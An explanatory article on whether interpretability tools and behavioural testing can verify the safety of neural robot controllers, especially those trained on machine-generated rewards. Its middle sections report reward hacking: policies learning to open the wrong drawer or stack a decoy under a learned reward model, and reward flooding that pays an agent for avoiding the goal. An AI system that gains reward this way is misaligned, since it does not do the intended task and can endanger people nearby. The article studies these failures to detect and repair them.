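# Can interpretability of policies trained on machine-generated rewards verify the safety of robot controllers?

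## What would it mean to verify a learned robot controller by looking inside it?

A robot controller is the program that turns sensor readings into motor commands. Engineers traditionally wrote controllers by hand, from equations of motion and explicit rules. Today the controller is often a neural network, a large set of numbers called weights that a training procedure adjusts until the robot performs well. Machine-learning researchers call such a network a policy, a term interchangeable with "controller". The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) lists household assistance, driving and medical assistance among the roles that learned policies are beginning to make viable. It also describes the weaknesses of these networks, which are hard to interpret, cope poorly with conditions unlike those they were trained in, and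 can fail on inputs that an adversary has slightly altered.

An engineer can read a hand-written controller line by line, but can print out every weight in a neural network and still have no idea why the robot's arm slowed down. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behaviour by the computations its internal parts perform, and they check the explanation by intervening on those parts. They do not yet know whether such an explanation can support a safety verdict before a robot goes into use. This question is pressing for policies whose training signal came from another model, because no engineer designed the measure of success by hand.

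### The closed loop and reinforcement learning

When a robot arm works at a bench near a person, cameras and joint sensors send its policy an observation many times a second. From each observation, the policy computes an action, such as a velocity for each joint. The motors carry out the action, and the next observation reflects the slightly changed state of the arm, the objects on the bench and the person. The policy and its physical surroundings therefore form a closed loop. A rollout is one run of this loop from a starting state to success, failure or a time limit.

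The usual mathematical description of this loop is the Markov decision process. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions, a rule P that gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action, a reward function R that assigns a number to each state and action, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Reinforcement learning searches for weights that make the expected discounted total as large as possible:

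E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps from now counts about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one. Training typically starts from random weights. The robot, usually a simulated one, performs many rollouts with some randomness in its actions. The training procedure compares the reward that followed each action with the typical reward for that situation, and adjusts the weights a little to make the better actions more probable. It repeats this over a very large number of steps. (Imitation learning, the main alternative, adjusts the weights so that the policy copies recorded demonstrations.) The procedure takes safety into account only if the reward does, and it doesn't prescribe how the network should arrive at its actions.

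The loop also makes a policy harder to check than an image classifier, whose answers don't affect which images it receives next. A policy's actions help determine which states it meets next, so small errors can build up, and safety depends on the loop as a whole. Marzari and colleagues point out that a policy can pass a robustness check at every time step and still end in a safety violation over a long run.

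### Writing down what must never happen

A safety property is a precise statement of what must never happen, over a stated set of starting conditions. Marzari and colleagues write it for a mobile robot that must not collide with anything, and the same form suits the arm. Let X₀ be the set of allowed starting states, U the set of unsafe states and sₜ the state at time step t. The property is:

for every s₀ ∈ X₀ and every t ≥ 0, sₜ ∉ U

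For the arm, a state includes the angles and speeds of the joints and the position and movement of the person. Suppose X₀ contains every state in which the arm is at rest and the person is at least a metre away, and U contains every state in which the arm is moving within 10 centimetres of the person. The property is then that whenever the arm starts at rest with the person at least a metre away, it will never move within 10 centimetres of the person.

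Whether the property holds depends on a rule for how each state leads to the next, which covers both the physics of the arm and the behaviour of the person. If the person may lunge at any speed, no useful controller can satisfy the property, since a moving arm needs some time to stop. An arm that never moves satisfies it but is useless, so engineers pair safety properties with requirements that something should eventually happen. Manganaris and colleagues give the example of an office robot that must never enter the conference room while people are using it, but must at some point visit the break room.

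A much weaker version covers one decision at a time. It requires that the policy never select a forbidden action for any sensor reading close to a given one. Marzari and colleagues give the example of a robot that has an obstacle directly ahead and must not choose "forward" under any sensor noise within a stated bound. This check needs no model of the surroundings, which makes it far more tractable, but it doesn't cover anything that happens after the action.

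### Three meanings of "verified"

People use "verified" to mean quite different things. In formal verification, it means that a mathematical proof shows a property holds for every case in a stated set. Manganaris and colleagues contrast this with falsification, a deliberate search for conditions under which the policy violates the property. Finding a collision proves that the policy can fail, but the policy may still be unsafe if the search finds none.

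"Verified" can also mean that engineers have put a statistical bound on failure. They draw test conditions from some distribution, run the policy and count the failures. If 300 independent rollouts pass without a collision, the engineers can be about 95 per cent confident that the collision rate under those conditions is below 1 per cent, because a policy that failed 1 per cent of the time would pass all 300 only about one time in twenty. The bound applies only to the distribution the tests were drawn from, so it does not cover loads, lighting or human behaviour that the distribution left out.

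A regulator or safety engineer might instead use "verified" to mean that someone responsible has judged the system acceptably safe for a stated use, based on a structured argument and its evidence. Such an argument is called a safety case, and it can include both proofs and test statistics.

An internal explanation contributes little to a statistical bound, which depends on the number of rollouts and how the engineers chose them, although it may suggest conditions worth testing. It is also not a proof, because it normally rests on experiments with a limited number of inputs, but it might help someone construct one. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) single out compact proofs as a promising direction. These proofs use an understanding of a network to shorten a formal argument about it.

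Evidence from inside the network fits most naturally in the safety case, where engineers have to give reasons why good behaviour in tests should continue elsewhere. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey mostly about language models, stress that two networks with identical outputs on a test set can compute them in very different ways. Imagine two robot arms that slow down near people in every test. One policy computes the distance from a depth camera, while the other responds to the orange vests that all the testers happened to wear. Their test records are the same, and only looking inside the policies or testing with someone not wearing an orange vest would tell them apart. Barez and colleagues therefore include guarantees that must hold beyond the tested inputs among the purposes that most need mechanistic analysis. They also acknowledge a clear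 gap between the explanations researchers can currently produce and any such guarantee.

### Four tools and one imagined neuron

Suppose an engineer records the activations inside the arm's policy over a few thousand rollouts. An activation is the single number that a neuron, one of the network's basic units, computes at each time step. One neuron's activation stays near 0 while the space around the arm is clear and rises towards 1 whenever something comes within about 30 centimetres. The engineer might label this neuron "obstacle close" and conclude that its activation makes the arm slow down. Four tools can help test that conclusion.

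A probe is a simple model that reads a quantity from a network's activations. The simulator supplies the true distance to the nearest object at every step, and the engineer fits a formula such as ŷ = w·h + b, where h is the list of activations in one layer, w and b are fitted, and ŷ is the predicted distance. If the predictions are accurate on fresh rollouts, the distance is decodable from that layer. The formula has to be simple for this to mean much, because a powerful enough probe could work out the distance itself from fragments of sensor data. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) includes this restriction in its method to avoid such trivial successes. Researchers also often train the same probe on random labels for comparison, but accuracy can mislead even then. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) cites a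 result of Voita and Titov in which a probe scored 97.5 on the real task and 91.9 on the random one, although a measure that also accounts for the effort of extraction differed almost sixfold between the two.

In an ablation, the engineer removes something from the network and observes what changes. The engineer holds the neuron at 0, its value for clear space, and runs the policy again with an obstacle nearby. If the arm now carries on at full speed, the neuron mattered. The engineer can also ablate a direction w that a probe has found across many neurons. Subtracting (h·w / ‖w‖²) w from the activations h removes their component along w and leaves the rest. A large effect might only reflect general damage, so a good experiment also removes the same number of randomly chosen directions, a control that *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*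 credits to Elazar and colleagues. The absence of an effect is also ambiguous because, as Barez and colleagues note, the network may hold the same information in a second place. In a robot, one altered action changes all later observations, so it makes sense to compare the immediate action first and then the whole rollout.

Activation patching replaces an activation with the value it had in another run. An engineer records one run with a hand 15 centimetres from the gripper and another with the arm in the same pose but no hand, then copies a neuron's value from the first run into the second. If the arm slows down with no hand there, that value was enough to cause the slowing. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) illustrate the logic in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* with a network that adds three digits. They hypothesise that some internal location holds the sum of the first two. The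 network outputs 6 for the input (1, 2, 3). They then replace the contents of that location with what it held for the input (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, the output must become 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. They require a match for every ordered pair of inputs. With three digits from 0 to 9, there are a million pairs, which a computer can test. There are too many possible camera images to test every pair, so patching a robot's controller provides evidence only from a sample.

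The sparse autoencoder addresses a different problem, namely that a single neuron is often the wrong unit to study. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and the imagined one might also become active whenever the gripper closes on a cup. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations h as a combination of a few active "features" from a large dictionary. In its standard form, training minimises

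‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where z is the list of feature strengths and D turns them back into activations. The squared term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the other term pushes most of the strengths to zero. A layer of 500 neurons might yield a dictionary of 4,000 features with a few dozen active at any moment, among them one for nearby obstacles and another for a closed gripper. Researchers then name each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most, so the name is a hypothesis that still needs an intervention to test it. Barez and colleagues describe several ways in which the method fails. In a poorly tuned autoencoder, 10 to 50 per cent of the dictionary may hardly ever activate. A general feature can also stay inactive because a more specific one has taken over part of its role, and this failure would be an unpleasant one near people: an "obstacle close" feature that works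 for boxes and chairs but stays at zero for a hand, because a separate "hand close" feature has absorbed that case.

### Information that is present and information that is used

The difference between what a probe establishes and what an intervention establishes is the most important one in this toolkit, and a toy policy makes it visible. Let c be the closeness of the nearest obstacle, from 0 (clear) to 1 (touching). Two neurons both compute it exactly, so h₁ = c and h₂ = c. The policy sets the speed of the arm, in metres per second, by

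speed = 0.5 × (1 − h₁) + 0 × h₂

A probe recovers the quantity of interest perfectly from h₂, because h₂ equals that quantity, but it does equally well on h₁, so probing cannot distinguish the two neurons. Suppose an obstacle comes close, so that c = 0.9 and the arm moves at 0.05 metres per second. Setting h₂ to 0 changes nothing, whereas setting h₁ to 0 sends the arm towards the obstacle at 0.5 metres per second. These interventions show that only h₁ helps keep the person safe.

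Real networks have no such formula to inspect, but they can contain neurons like h₂. A layer may hold information left over from earlier processing that no later part of the network uses. Geiger and colleagues construct a small network in which a probe finds information that, by design, has no causal role. The review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) treats this disconnect between the probe and the original network as a main limitation of the method. For a safety argument, this means that a policy can represent the distance to a person and still ignore the person.

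Interventions have weaknesses too. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) evaluates them by their completeness (how thoroughly they change the intended property) and their selectivity (how little they change everything else). An intervention that falls short on either can give a false picture of what the network uses. A positive result may also cover only part of the mechanism. A circuit is a set of parts and connections that carries out one identifiable computation. Ideally it is necessary for a behaviour, so that removing it degrades the behaviour, and sufficient to reproduce the behaviour by itself. Barez and colleagues report that circuits rarely meet both conditions while staying small, and that they typically account for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in behaviour. That may be a respectable result in science, but verifying a safety property that must hold in every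 case requires more, because the rare dangerous case may well lie in the unexplained remainder.

### Explaining the network and explaining the closed loop

Suppose, generously, that the engineer overcomes all these difficulties and understands the arm's policy completely. The policy contains a simple rule that commands a full stop when anything comes within 30 centimetres. Is the arm safe?

Even when the network does exactly what the explanation predicts, whether the safety property holds depends on things outside the network. Suppose an arm moving at 1 metre per second starts braking 30 centimetres from a person. If it brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it travels another 10 centimetres, and if the person stands still, it stops 20 centimetres away and the property holds. With a heavy load in the gripper, the braking might drop to 2 metres per second squared. The arm then needs 25 centimetres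 to stop and is still moving when it is less than 10 centimetres from the person, which violates the property. If the brakes work normally but the person walks towards the arm at 1.5 metres per second, the person would cover 30 centimetres in the fifth of a second the arm needs to stop, so the two collide before it stops. A camera that delivers its images late has a similar effect.

This limit is part of the field's definition. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require a valid mechanistic explanation to be about the network itself and to leave out properties of the wider system. That excludes friction, payloads, sensor delays and people. Conversely, a control loop can be safe even if its network is opaque, for instance if a mechanical limiter keeps the arm too slow and weak to do harm on contact.

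Formal proof has the same problem. Marzari and colleagues observe that most verification methods assume the dynamics are known or accurately approximated, whereas real systems face disturbances and conditions that change over time. A proof about the closed loop must at least include explicit assumptions about the surroundings, which an explanation of the network need not do. But the explanation can show which assumptions matter. For example, an engineer who knows that the policy stops at 30 centimetres whatever the speed or load also knows to measure the braking distance with the heaviest object the arm will ever carry.

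## How do machine-generated rewards shape a controller, and what can go wrong?

Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy's weights to increase reward, so the reward strongly influences what the robot learns to do. Writing a good reward is difficult. An obvious one for opening a drawer gives 1 when the drawer is open and 0 otherwise, but a robot that starts with random movements may never open it and so never get a signal to learn from. Engineers therefore add smaller rewards for intermediate steps such as reaching the handle, which is called reward shaping, and adjust the amounts until training works. *EUREKA* (Ma, Liang et al., 2023) cites a survey in which 92 per cent of reinforcement-learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by trial and error, and 89 per cent considered their own rewards suboptimal.

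Machine-generated rewards replace much of this work. A language model can write the reward as code, or a learned model can score video of the robot. Both methods can lead to reward hacking, where the controller earns a high reward without doing what the designer intended.

### Reward code from a language model

Eureka, a system built by Ma and colleagues, gives the language model GPT-4 a description of the task and the part of the simulator's source code that lists the available quantities, such as fingertip positions. GPT-4 then writes 16 candidate reward functions in Python. Eureka trains a policy in simulation on each candidate that runs, and measures how well each policy performs the task. It returns the best candidate to GPT-4 with a summary of how the task score and each term of the reward changed during training, and asks for 16 revisions. The summary helps GPT-4 identify problems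 that the task score alone would not reveal, such as a term that never changed during training. Each search has five such rounds, and the researchers ran five searches per task, producing up to 400 reward functions for each task.

The resulting rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83 per cent of 29 simulated tasks. But Eureka still needs a person to define success, because it ranks candidate rewards by a task score. The benchmarks supplied a score for every task, and for the 20 two-handed tasks it was whether the policy succeeded. GPT-4 only has to find a reward that is easier to learn from than this score. If the score leaves out something important, such as wear on the motors, the search does not check for it.

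The omission becomes a problem when the policy leaves the simulator. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *DrEureka*, point out that a policy can often raise its simulated score by overexerting the motors, so a search that selects on the score tends to favour reward code without penalties for doing so. Their solution was to add a safety instruction to the prompt. For a four-legged robot that should run at 2 metres per second, they asked for steady movement, a level torso at a height of about 0.34 metres, and smooth leg movements that stay away from the joint limits. GPT-4 produced a reward with five factors:

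reward = e^(−|v − 2|) × e^(−5|h − 0.34|) × e^(−5g) × L × e^(−0.1a)

Here v is the forward speed, h the height of the torso, g a measure of its tilt, and a the size of the change from the previous action. L is 0 if any joint is beyond its limit and 1 otherwise. Because the factors multiply, a robot running at the right speed with one joint beyond its limit gets no reward for that step.

DrEureka also chooses how much to vary the simulated physics during training, a technique called domain randomisation that prepares the policy for differences between the simulator and reality. It first changes one physical parameter at a time, such as friction, and records the range over which an initial policy still works. These ranges form what the researchers call a physics prior, and GPT-4 picks the training ranges within them. The researchers tested the policies on a real Unitree Go1 robot on a five-metre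 track:

| How the researchers trained the policy | Mean forward speed (m/s) |
|---|---|
| Plain Eureka, without safety instruction or randomisation | 0.0 |
| DrEureka's reward, without randomisation | 1.21 |
| Human-designed reward and randomisation | 1.32 |
| DrEureka, average of 16 configurations | 1.66 |
| DrEureka, best configuration | 1.83 |
| DrEureka's reward, with randomisation chosen without the physics prior | 0.09 |

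The first two rows differ mainly in the reward, so the safety instruction probably made the difference between a robot that failed to walk and one that moved at a reasonable speed. The last row is more worrying. Without the prior, 15 of 16 policies moved jerkily and dangerously, and many immediately triggered the cut-out that protects the motors, even though they had trained on the same reward code as the successful policies, including its factor for smooth actions. The researchers discovered the problem by running the policies on the robot, and they list as a limitation that they had no method for choosing among policies beforehand.

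### Success checks and debugging

More recent systems rely on coding agents, which are language models that write, run and revise programs largely on their own. *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie et al., 2026) uses them to automate training on physical two-armed robots. A person records a few minutes of labelled successes and failures and states how accurate and fast the success check has to be. The agent then writes a program that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. For a zip tie, the program segments images from two cameras, because one view could be misleading, and tests whether the strap passes through the head. For inserting a pin, it combines the visual alignment with the gripper's height and an estimate of the contact force.

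The agents can't raise the success rate by rewriting the check, because it is fixed while they improve the policy, but the policy can still exploit any mistake in it. The reported success rate of 99 per cent also allows for eight retries. If eight attempts were independent, a policy that succeeded 44 per cent of the time would reach the same figure. Xiao and colleagues stress that their retries are not independent, since the robot sees the previous failure and can recover from it. Success after retries is a sensible measure of usefulness, but a botched attempt near a person's hand doesn't lower the score if a later one succeeds. The system handles such risks separately, with hard limits on where and how the robot may move.

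In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) treat faulty reward code as a debugging problem. They worked mainly with grid puzzles in which an agent may have to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and they found two common faults. In reward flooding, rewards for intermediate steps pile up without the agent finishing the task. Suppose the code gives a reward of 0.2 for every time step the agent holds the key, and 1 for reaching the goal. Ignoring discounting, an agent that carries the key for 100 time steps collects 20, so it gets more reward by avoiding the goal. The other fault is that the language model misunderstands what the simulator's variables mean.

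One known way to avoid flooding is to give the agent a bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from state s to s′, where Φ(s) rates how promising s is. This leaves the best policy unchanged, because the agent loses what it gained if it returns to where it started. The code that language models write doesn't have to follow this form, so Wang and colleagues don't claim that it leaves the best policy unchanged. They train the agent briefly and raise a warning if its average reward exceeds 0.5 while it succeeds less than 20 per cent of the time. The language model then revises the code. On one puzzle, this process achieved 97.6 per cent success, compared with 2.3 per cent without shaping.

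It is less clear that the diagnosis caused the improvement. When the researchers included the same general advice in the initial prompt, refinement showed no statistically significant benefit in any of six comparisons across three language models after correction for multiple testing. The warning also misfired on simulated running tasks, which have no clear point of success. Because it depends on a low success rate, it can't detect a reward that teaches the robot to do the task more often but also to do something harmful more often.

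### Scores from a learned visual model

Reward code needs measurements, such as how many millimetres a drawer is open. A simulator can report these, but a physical robot often has little more than camera images. A reward model is a network that scores the robot's execution, usually from video and an instruction. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained two such models on about 45,000 scored episodes from real robots. Existing recordings mostly show successes, so they created artificial failures by pairing a video with an instruction the robot had not carried out, or by cutting the video off before the robot finished. The models grade the progress in each episode from 1 to 5. On a benchmark of 2,831 episodes, they ranked first and fourth out of 22 models, though no model did well on every task.

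In the same work, Lee and colleagues compared a reward model's accuracy on held-out episodes with the performance of policies trained on it in three simulated manipulation tasks. The two were strongly correlated (r = 0.83), which is a reason to trust accurate reward models. This suggests checking whether the reward model separates successes from failures and whether the policy succeeds more often as training goes on.

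*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) showed that a reward can pass both checks while the policy learns to act on the wrong object. A robot arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt counted as a success if the middle drawer ended at least 54 millimetres open, and as a wrong-object failure if the task failed and the robot opened the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further.

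They used a diffusion policy, a network that starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a short sequence of actions. They first trained it to imitate demonstrations, then fine-tuned it with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, over 5,040 practice episodes per training run. The reward came from Robometer, another recent general-purpose reward model, which estimated the probability of success from eight video frames. They kept Robometer's weights fixed and measured the real outcomes from the simulator's state, which Robometer does not receive as input.

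Over five training runs with Robometer's rewards, success rose by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-object failures rose by 10.9. As a control, the researchers trained five more policies from the same starting point, with the same algorithm and budget, but rewarded them for how far the middle drawer actually opened. Success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error. The fault therefore lies in the reward, not the task or the algorithm. RoboReward's larger model produced the same pattern as Robometer, with success up 5.9 points and wrong-object failures up 11.6, even though its training data included videos with mismatched instructions.

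The researchers also ran the policies on a physical Franka Research 3 arm without further training, with 120 trials per condition. The table gives the percentage of executions with each outcome. The last row gives the results for a repair that they derived from their explanation of the fault.

| Reward used in fine-tuning | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, Franka arm | Wrong drawer, Franka arm |
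|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 17.2 | 14.1 | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| Robometer | 27.4 | 25.0 | 17.5 | 24.2 |
| True opening of the middle drawer | 31.1 | 15.7 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| Robometer on re-rendered frames | 31.3 | 16.0 | 18.3 | 10.8 |

On the real arm, the Robometer policies succeeded more often than the control policies, but they also opened the wrong drawer more often, by 14.2 percentage points (95 per cent interval about 4 to 25).

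The accuracy check fails because the failures that matter, those involving the wrong object, are too small a share of the total to lower the overall score much. A common measure of accuracy is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. For Robometer on the initial policy's executions, this was 0.85. Of the 424 failures, 352 were of other kinds, mostly with little progress, and Robometer ranked successes above these 91 per cent of the time. For the 72 wrong-object failures, the rate was only 54 per cent, where chance would give 50. The overall figure is the weighted average of the two rates, 0.83 × 0.914 + 0.17 × 0.539 ≈ 0.85.

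### Why training amplifies the wrong object

Luo and colleagues explain the result with an idealised version of training, which maximises the average reward minus a charge for moving away from the initial policy:

E_π[r] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ gives the probability of each possible rollout under the initial policy, and π gives it under the new one. The KL divergence, Σ π(τ) log(π(τ)/π₀(τ)) over all rollouts τ, measures how far apart the two are, and β sets the price of that distance. To find the optimum, treat each π(τ) as a free variable, with a multiplier c to make the probabilities sum to 1, and set the derivative to zero:

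r(τ) − β log(π(τ)/π₀(τ)) − β − c = 0

Solving for π(τ) and absorbing the constants gives:

π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) × exp(r(τ)/β)

The optimum therefore keeps the initial policy's rollouts but reweights them by exp(r/β), so rollouts with higher scores become more common. A smaller β strengthens this effect. The following example uses the real initial shares from the drawer task, β = 0.5, and made-up scores that are the same for every rollout with a given outcome.

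| Outcome | Initial share | Score r | exp(r/0.5) | Share × weight | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.6 | 3.32 | 0.571 | 32% |
| Wrong object | 14.1% | 0.5 | 2.72 | 0.383 | 21% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.1 | 1.22 | 0.839 | 47% |

The reward model in this example scores success above handling the wrong object, yet both become more common, while the other failures become rarer. When β is large, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, so an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average score is above the average over all rollouts. That average is only 0.24 here because most of the other rollouts fumble and achieve nothing, so opening the wrong drawer, with a score of 0.5, is well above average.

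Stronger optimisation might help or hurt, depending on which outcome has the very highest scores. With β = 0.05, the example ends at 90 per cent success and 10 per cent wrong-object failures. If these two outcomes swap scores, it ends at 14 per cent success and 86 per cent wrong-object failures. Luo and colleagues saw something like this second case in separate experiments, where they froze the policy and trained only a selector among 24 fixed noise sequences. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54.

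### A prediction and a repair

The rule needs only rollouts of the initial policy, so Luo and colleagues could test it before training. In a second task, the robot was supposed to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block and ignore a decoy cube. The initial policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy competed directly with stacking the target. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from the second position. With a decoy of nearly the same red in that position, the average score was 0.67 for stacking the decoy and 0.55 for stacking the target, and they predicted that training would make the error more common. They predicted no increase if the cubes swapped places, or if the decoy stayed in the second position but training also included a blue decoy, which Robometer could more easily distinguish from the target.

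All three predictions held. Stacks of the decoy rose from 20 to 69 per cent in the first arrangement and fell from 18 per cent to zero in both of the others. The rule was right about the direction in all nine studies on the two tasks, and the researchers had made seven of the nine predictions before training. This is strong evidence for the mechanism, although both tasks were simulated.

The rule has two weaknesses as a safety check. Someone must choose in advance which kind of failure to label, so the rule can't warn of a hazard nobody thought of. It also only reweights behaviour the initial policy already shows, whereas fine-tuning a whole network can create new behaviour.

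Wrong-object failures score highly because the robot visibly moves something, so the researchers removed that movement from the images. After each simulated execution, they restored the recorded states, put every object not named in the instruction back in its initial position, rendered the frames again and gave them to Robometer. A robot that had wrongly opened the upper drawer then appeared to have done nothing. On the drawer task, the new policies did about as well as those trained on the true opening of the drawer. In the stacking arrangement where the error had grown to 69 per cent, it disappeared, and success rose from 19 to 82 per cent. Rendering the frames again without moving the objects back did not help.

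The researchers also tried a simpler repair, giving no reward whenever an unnamed object moved by more than a millimetre, but 85 of the initial policy's 88 successes also nudged another drawer. Training on this rule reduced successes from 88 to 25 out of 512. The repair that worked puts unnamed objects back before Robometer scores the scene, so the reward contains no penalty for disturbing them. If the robot knocked over a glass while opening the correct drawer, the glass would be upright in the scored images. Engineers who care about such damage would have to penalise it separately.

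### What someone can learn by inspecting the reward

People can read reward code. One of the examples in *EUREKA* contains an "angular velocity penalty", which is presumably meant to discourage a robot hand from spinning an object too fast. The penalty is zero up to an angular speed of 0.5 and 0.2 × exp(−5 × (speed − 0.5)) above it. That is about 0.12 at a speed of 0.6 but only 0.001 at a speed of 1.5, so the penalty almost vanishes when the object is spinning fastest. A reviewer reading the code can spot this quickly, and can also see what is missing. DrEureka's running reward has terms for the robot's own posture and joints but none for obstacles or people, so its safety instruction did nothing to teach the robot to avoid a pedestrian.

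A reward network contains no such text. Luo and colleagues could study Robometer only through its scores, so they rescored the same videos with different instructions. With the instruction "pick up the cup", the scores fell to almost zero, so they clearly depend on the type of task. With an instruction to open the top drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to the videos in which the robot had opened the middle one. Such tests can expose a fault, but they don't provide a complete list of what the network rewards.

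Even a perfect understanding of the reward would not explain the policy. DrEureka's 15 dangerous policies trained on the same code as the ones that ran smoothly. The stacking results raise a subtler problem, similar to the unintended goals researchers have found in policies trained on mazes and games. Training on Robometer eliminated wrong-object stacks and greatly increased success when the target was in the second position, but it mostly produced stacks of the near-red decoy when the decoy was there. A policy that had learned to take the cube in the second position, whatever its colour, would fit both results. The researchers tested each policy only in the arrangement it had trained on, so we can't tell from the high success rate whether the successful policy recognises the red cube or just reaches for the second position.

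## How much can behavioural testing establish?

Behavioural testing judges a policy only by what it does in simulated or physical rollouts. Anyone with the robot could swap the cubes and run the stacking policy again to find out quickly whether it recognises the red cube or just reaches for the second position. The tester needs no access to the network's weights and no theory of how they work. A test on the real robot also covers the whole closed loop, including the brakes, the camera delay and the grip of the floor, which an explanation of the network leaves out. Running DrEureka's policies on the robot showed the researchers which ones moved dangerously.

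### The arithmetic of clean runs

Suppose a policy causes a collision with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a collision is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit on p is the value at which such a clean record would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and −ln 0.05 is about 3, so the limit is roughly 3/n.

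| Trials, all without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Forty trials without a failure are compatible with a policy that hits someone once in every 14 attempts. A Bayesian calculation gives nearly the same answer. *Memory Without Curation* (2026) starts by treating every success rate as equally likely, then uses a Beta(s + 1, n − s + 1) distribution to describe the uncertainty after s successes in n rollouts. For 40 successes out of 40, this puts the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate at 7.0 per cent, or about one in 14.

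For a robot that works continuously, engineers count hours instead of trials. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of none in T hours is e^(−λT), which falls to 0.05 when λT is about 3. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per million hours, they would need about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, or about 4.7 million hours with one. Three million hours is 342 years for one robot running day and night. A fleet of 100 robots would need almost three and a half years, and any change to the policy's weights in that time would restart the count, unless the engineers could argue that the change was harmless.

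ISO 13849-1, the international standard for safety-related parts of machine control systems, includes targets stricter than one failure per million hours. It sorts safety functions into performance levels by their average probability of dangerous failure per hour. Level d covers rates from 10⁻⁷ up to 10⁻⁶, so one failure per million hours is at its lenient end, and level e covers rates from 10⁻⁸ up to 10⁻⁷. Demonstrating level e by failure-free operation alone would take at least 30 million hours. Engineers normally calculate the rate instead, from the reliability of the components and the redundancy of the design. This works for an emergency stop, whose relays wear out at known rates, but not for a neural network that misjudges an unfamiliar scene, because that error isn't caused by a component wearing out.

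### Trials that count for less than they seem

The bound assumes independent trials, but robot trials often aren't independent. A robot might complete 3,000 rollouts without failure by picking up 100 different objects 30 times each. If failure depends mostly on the object, the repetitions add little, and for a claim about new objects the sample size is closer to 100. The upper limit is then about 3 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of robot hands and their evaluation, likewise advises that the number of objects, not the number of rollouts, matters for claims about unseen objects.

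Industrial work creates another kind of dependence. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of simulated factory tasks, robots do one job after another without anyone resetting the scene, so each job starts from whatever the last one left behind. A dropped part may spoil the next ten jobs. Treating those jobs as separate trials would understate the uncertainty, so the paper recommends either modelling the dependence explicitly or using whole runs as the statistical unit, which can reduce a large number of jobs to a handful of data points.

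### How researchers test robot policies now

Physical trials are slow because someone has to reset the scene and record the outcome. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual number at 20 to 40 per policy. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, uses ten trials per task and cautions that the 95 per cent interval for a single task then extends about 30 percentage points either side of a success rate near 50 per cent. With 100 trials, it extends about 10 points. Even for ten successes in ten trials, the interval reported in *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) runs from 72 to 100 per cent.

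Small samples can still reveal large differences. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) changed how they trained a policy by imitation and tested it on a physical UR5e arm with objects in unseen positions. Successes rose from 3 to 35 out of 40, far more than chance would explain. Most claimed improvements are much smaller. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of 60 against 70 per cent success over 20 trials each. The standard error of that difference is about 15 points, so a 10-point gap is only weak evidence of a real improvement. The survey also cites an audit of results on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks, which found that many reported improvements were not statistically significant.

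An ordinary significance test is unreliable if the experimenter keeps testing two policies until one is clearly ahead, because each extra look at the data adds to the risk of a false alarm. Five looks at the 5 per cent level raise that risk to about 14 per cent. Sequential tests set stricter thresholds so that the total risk stays fixed no matter when the experimenter stops. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) introduced such a test for robot policies. According to *Physical AI*, this approach compares policies using 10 to 50 trials and needs up to 32 per cent fewer trials than equally reliable alternatives.

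Experimenters can also favour their own policy without meaning to, for instance by placing an object where it is easier to grasp. In *RoboArena* (2025), evaluators choose their own tasks and surroundings, run two policies without knowing which is which, and then state a preference. The project collected 612 comparisons of seven policies at seven academic institutions. *RoboColosseum* (2026) reports that the resulting ranking agreed better with an exhaustive reference ranking than conventional testing at a single site did, but points out that RoboArena used only one type of robot. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* criticises the project for reporting neither confidence intervals nor the number of trials for each policy. The ranking also doesn't show how often the best policy fails, so all seven could be dangerous.

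### What simulation can add

Three million hours of operation is feasible in simulation. A simulator running 1,000 times faster than real time would take 125 days on one machine, and engineers can run many copies in parallel. But the bound would apply to the simulated robot, and the real one may behave differently.

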